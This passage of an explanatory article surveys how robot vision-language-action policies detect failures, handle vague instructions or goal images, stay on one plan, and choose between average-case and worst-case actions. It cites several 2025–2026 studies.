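But a real copy keeps the same weights at every step, so its shifts add up to σ, with variance σ². With ten steps, the first answer is ten times too small. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) found this error in an existing method, which recovered only 6% to 23% of the correct variance on three simulated tasks. Their corrected version came within 0.2% of it.

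Keller and colleagues measure familiarity directly, by comparing the policy's internal features for the current scene with its features for training scenes. With a single training scene at distance d, their score is approximately

u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly familiarity fades. The score is 0 for an identical scene, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. Across ten simulated tasks, its rank correlation with failure was 0.77, against 0.75 for disagreement between two policies. Simply counting each task's training demonstrations gave 0.82, so both scores mainly reflected which tasks the training had covered. Unfamiliar scenes also don't always lead to failure. Some changes that the score detected almost perfectly lowered success by less than 20 percentage points, while others lowered it to zero.

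The spread of sampled actions can be measured with only one policy, run several times from different random noise. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the actions are spread out. The method predicted 91% of failures in the paper's tests. In the example of the two white mugs, neither condition holds, so it would not raise an alarm.

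### Do the scores respond to a vague instruction?

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested whether such scores rise when instructions are vaguer. They gave π0.5 ten simulated tabletop tasks with specific, default and vague wordings but the same camera images. With the usual method, which considers changes only to the last layer of the network, the scores barely changed. When the researchers also fed that layer the policy's encodings of the images and the instruction, all but one of the scores rose as the wording became vaguer.

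This is encouraging, but the researchers fitted the method partly on successful runs that used the specific wording. The vague wording was therefore less like the fitting data, as well as less clear, and either difference could have caused the rise.

Results from Keller and colleagues suggest that familiarity matters a great deal. They changed the instructions of familiar tasks and measured how often a changed input scored higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance:

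| Change to the instruction | Familiarity, image and text features | Familiarity, action features | Two-policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, at the start | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Pronouns instead of object names, at the start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrase, during the task | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "Do not" added, during the task | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These scores almost perfectly detected both paraphrases, which keep the meaning, and pronouns, which can leave the objects unclear. They detected an added "do not" less reliably, even though it reverses the task. A robot that stopped whenever the scores were high would often stop for harmless rewording and sometimes continue when the meaning had changed.

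A more direct approach is to list the possible readings, as Yuan and colleagues do. This can show that "just put the cup away" could refer to either of two bins, even when every movement the robot considers is clear and familiar.

### Detectors that read a VLA's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector that learns from a VLA's own successes and failures. At each moment τ, it takes the features e_τ from the VLA's final layer, and a small network g turns them into a number. The score at time t is

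s_t = sum of sigmoid(g(e_τ)) over all moments up to t

The sigmoid function keeps each term between 0 and 1. Training raises the score for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones, and conformal prediction sets the threshold for an alarm.

The researchers tested SAFE on three VLAs, using two simulator benchmarks and a real arm. On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, SAFE scored a failed run higher than a successful one 78% of the time. The figure was 74% for the best method based on distances between features and 71% for measuring the spread of ten sampled actions. SAFE also did best on the real arm, across 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each.

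Collecting examples of robot failures can be costly or dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need them. It raises an alarm if the model's features differ too much from the training data or if successive plans disagree. A VLA usually predicts more movements than the robot carries out before the next prediction, so consecutive plans overlap, and comparing them takes almost no extra computing. On six real tasks with π0.5, the detector scored between 0.63 and 0.96 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, and added 1 to 3 milliseconds per prediction.

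*SAFE*'s examples of failure are missed grasps, poor insertions, slipping objects and robots that freeze. It gives no separate detection rate for wrong-object failures. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the policy's features and plans may look normal.

That is a serious gap, because wrong-object failures are common. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, a simulator benchmark by Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), policies acted on the wrong object about 30% of the time in cluttered scenes. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 failures of another VLA and estimated that it had chosen the wrong target in 24% of them.

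### Monitors that check the task itself

A monitor has to compare the robot's behaviour with the task to catch mistakes that the robot makes smoothly and confidently. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks relations such as those between the gripper and an object or between an object and its destination. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses statistics to detect erratic movements and a vision-language model to detect steady movements that don't advance the task.

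Vision-language models are far from reliable at judging whether a robot's attempt succeeded or how it failed. Guru and colleagues tested four of them on sorting videos of attempts into success and four types of failure. The best averaged 52% accuracy. The models often reported contact with an object when the gripper had touched nothing.

Shen and colleagues had more success with GPT-6 Astra as a live supervisor. The supervisor checks progress through the robot's cameras, rewords the instruction if the robot stalls or chooses the wrong target, and can briefly take over the arm. In one simulated scene, the instruction called for a tool to peel a cucumber, and the robot picked up a knife. The supervisor reworded the instruction to specify the green-handled peeler, but the robot still delivered the knife. The supervisor then moved the gripper to the peeler, and the robot's policy finished the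 task.

Across 200 scenes, supervision raised success from 57.5% to 70.5%. It rescued 37 of 85 failures but lost 11 of 115 earlier successes. If b is the policy's success rate alone, r the share of successes it keeps and s the share of failures the supervisor rescues, then

success with supervision = b × r + (1 − b) × s

Here r was 0.904 and s was 0.435. At these rates, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time alone would fall to about 86% with the supervisor, because it has more successes to lose. A better policy therefore needs a supervisor that interferes less.

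These systems received their tasks in words, and the supervisor's advantage depends on those words being clear. If a goal image fits two mugs equally well, neither the robot nor a supervisor that sees only the image and the scene can tell which one the user meant.

### Keeping to one plan

A robot can also fail by switching between plans. Suppose its task is to cook a slice of bread in a pan and then return it to its plate. While the robot holds the bread above the table, the current camera frame looks much the same on the way to the pan and on the way back. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IntentVLA* that a policy that sees only this frame may choose a different plan each time it predicts new movements.

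If p(z) is the probability of plan z at one prediction and q(z) at the next, and the two choices are independent, the chance of a switch is

1 − sum over z of p(z) × q(z)

With two equally likely plans, this is 50%. If recent history raises one plan to 95% at both predictions, it falls to 9.5%.

IntentVLA gives the policy a compact summary of the last 16 camera frames, about half a second. Lian and colleagues tested it on AliasBench, a set of 12 simulated tasks they built around such look-alike moments, with 100 demonstrations per task:

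| Policy | Back and forth | Crossing paths | Two arms | Several goals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 6.0% | 15.7% | 5.5% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| MemoryVLA, which stores past observations | 13.3% | 22.7% | 4.0% | 16.7% | 14.9% |
| Four frames spread over the last 16 | 31.8% | 47.3% | 6.0% | 18.7% | 28.1% |
| IntentVLA | 49.3% | 74.7% | 17.0% | 31.3% | 45.8% |

The researchers measured switching indirectly, by how much consecutive plans differed where they overlapped. This difference was 17.6% lower with IntentVLA than with the four-frame policy. On a real two-armed robot, each policy had 50 attempts at putting four snacks in a bag. IntentVLA packed an average of 1.86 snacks per attempt, compared with 1.20 for the policy that saw only the current frame, but IntentVLA packed all four in only three attempts.

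The gains were smaller on standard benchmarks. Compared with the policy that saw only the current frame, success rose from 96.5% to 98.6% on LIBERO, from 47.8% to 57.0% on RoboCasa and from 65.3% to 72.9% on SimplerEnv. Lian and colleagues report a 4.7-point lead over the best earlier result on SimplerEnv, but their table lists MemoryVLA at 71.9%, which makes the lead 1.0 point.

Here, "intent" means the plan the robot is already following. Half a second of history can help it finish moving the mug it chose, but if it chose the guest's mug, the same history makes it more likely to finish the wrong task.

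### Choosing an action that suits several readings

Sometimes one action satisfies every interpretation of the goal, as fetching the red mug did. Copying a goal image exactly can also satisfy them all where practical, but it doesn't help when the interpretations differ about something the image doesn't show.

Suppose the goal image shows an empty kitchen table, and the table now has a pile of papers on it. The user might want the papers in a drawer or in the recycling bin, and the finished table would look the same. The papers look like junk mail, so the robot gives recycling a probability of 98%. The costs below are invented:

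| Action | User wants to keep the papers (2%) | User wants to recycle them (98%) | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle them | 100 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Put them in the drawer | 0 | 3 | 2.94 | 3 |
| Leave them | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Let C(a, z) be the cost of action a if reading z is right, and p(z) the probability of that reading. Average planning chooses the action with the smallest

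sum over z of p(z) × C(a, z)

and worst-case planning chooses the action with the smallest

maximum of C(a, z) over all plausible readings z

A robot that plans for the best average outcome recycles the papers, while one that plans for the worst case puts them in the drawer. Using the drawer is slightly worse on average but avoids a small chance of a large loss.

Worst-case planning depends heavily on which readings count as plausible. A third reading, with a probability of one in a thousand, might be that the photo is out of date and the user needs the papers on the table tonight. If putting them in the drawer would then carry a penalty of 50, leaving them out has the smallest worst-case penalty, so the robot never clears the table. Yet this reading raises the average penalty for using the drawer by only about 0.05. The robot could ignore readings below some probability, or use conformal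 prediction to choose the set, but it would then have no protection if a reading it left out was the correct one.

No published experiment appears to have compared these two rules on robots that take goal images or demonstration videos. None seems to have had such robots search for one action that suits every interpretation, either.

### Reversible steps and unmentioned objects

Putting the papers in the drawer is also easier to undo than putting them in the bin. A robot can often start with steps that are easy to reverse and useful whatever was meant, such as gathering the papers into a pile, and leave the bin until last. Short action sequences, like those Entangle uses when its movements depend only weakly on the video, give the robot more chances to change course. But the robot has to know which actions can be undone, for example that opening a sealed letter is irreversible, unlike opening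 a drawer.

Shen and colleagues designed their supervisor to intervene while a mistake is still reversible, but they didn't measure reversibility or test whether taking reversible steps first prevents harm. No one seems to have run that test for visual specifications yet.

Leaving unmentioned objects alone is a related precaution. A developer can add a penalty to the cost of the task:

total cost = task cost + λ × (sum of changes to unmentioned objects)

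A larger λ makes the robot more careful but may also stop it from moving a cup that is in the way. Such rules have had mixed results. In Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot penalized for any change left the vase intact but broke the toy train. Luo and colleagues' robot became much less successful when they withheld reward whenever unnamed objects moved.

Goal images raise a further difficulty because a photo includes every visible object, so none goes unmentioned. A robot could leave alone anything that already matches the photo, but this rule doesn't determine what it should do with an object that doesn't match, such as last week's newspaper.

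### Stopping or handing over

If no action is acceptable under every plausible reading, the robot can stop, but this could leave much of its work undone. In their experiments, Keller and colleagues passed the most uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy, which stood in for a person. To stay within two percentage points of that policy's success rate, the robot could keep only 30% of the situations using the best familiarity score to measure uncertainty, and 21% using disagreement between two policies. With nobody to take over, the other 70% or more would have gone unfinished.

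Those figures come from an experiment in which the policy had no training on seven of the ten tasks. In a second experiment, the policy had trained on all ten, but the researchers changed the scenes and instructions. It could then handle 76% of the situations without handing them over. Both experiments were simulations, and the robot handed over control before it moved, so neither tested stopping halfway through a task. That can be risky, for instance if the robot is holding a full pan.

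### Incidents outside the laboratory

There appear to be no public reports of a deployed robot causing damage or injury because it misread a goal image or a demonstration video. This is only weak evidence of safety, because most published uses of visual specifications are experiments or company demonstrations, and a misreading could be hard to recognise afterwards. For example, if a robot threw away papers its user wanted to keep, a report might describe a sorting error and never mention that the goal image showed only an empty table.
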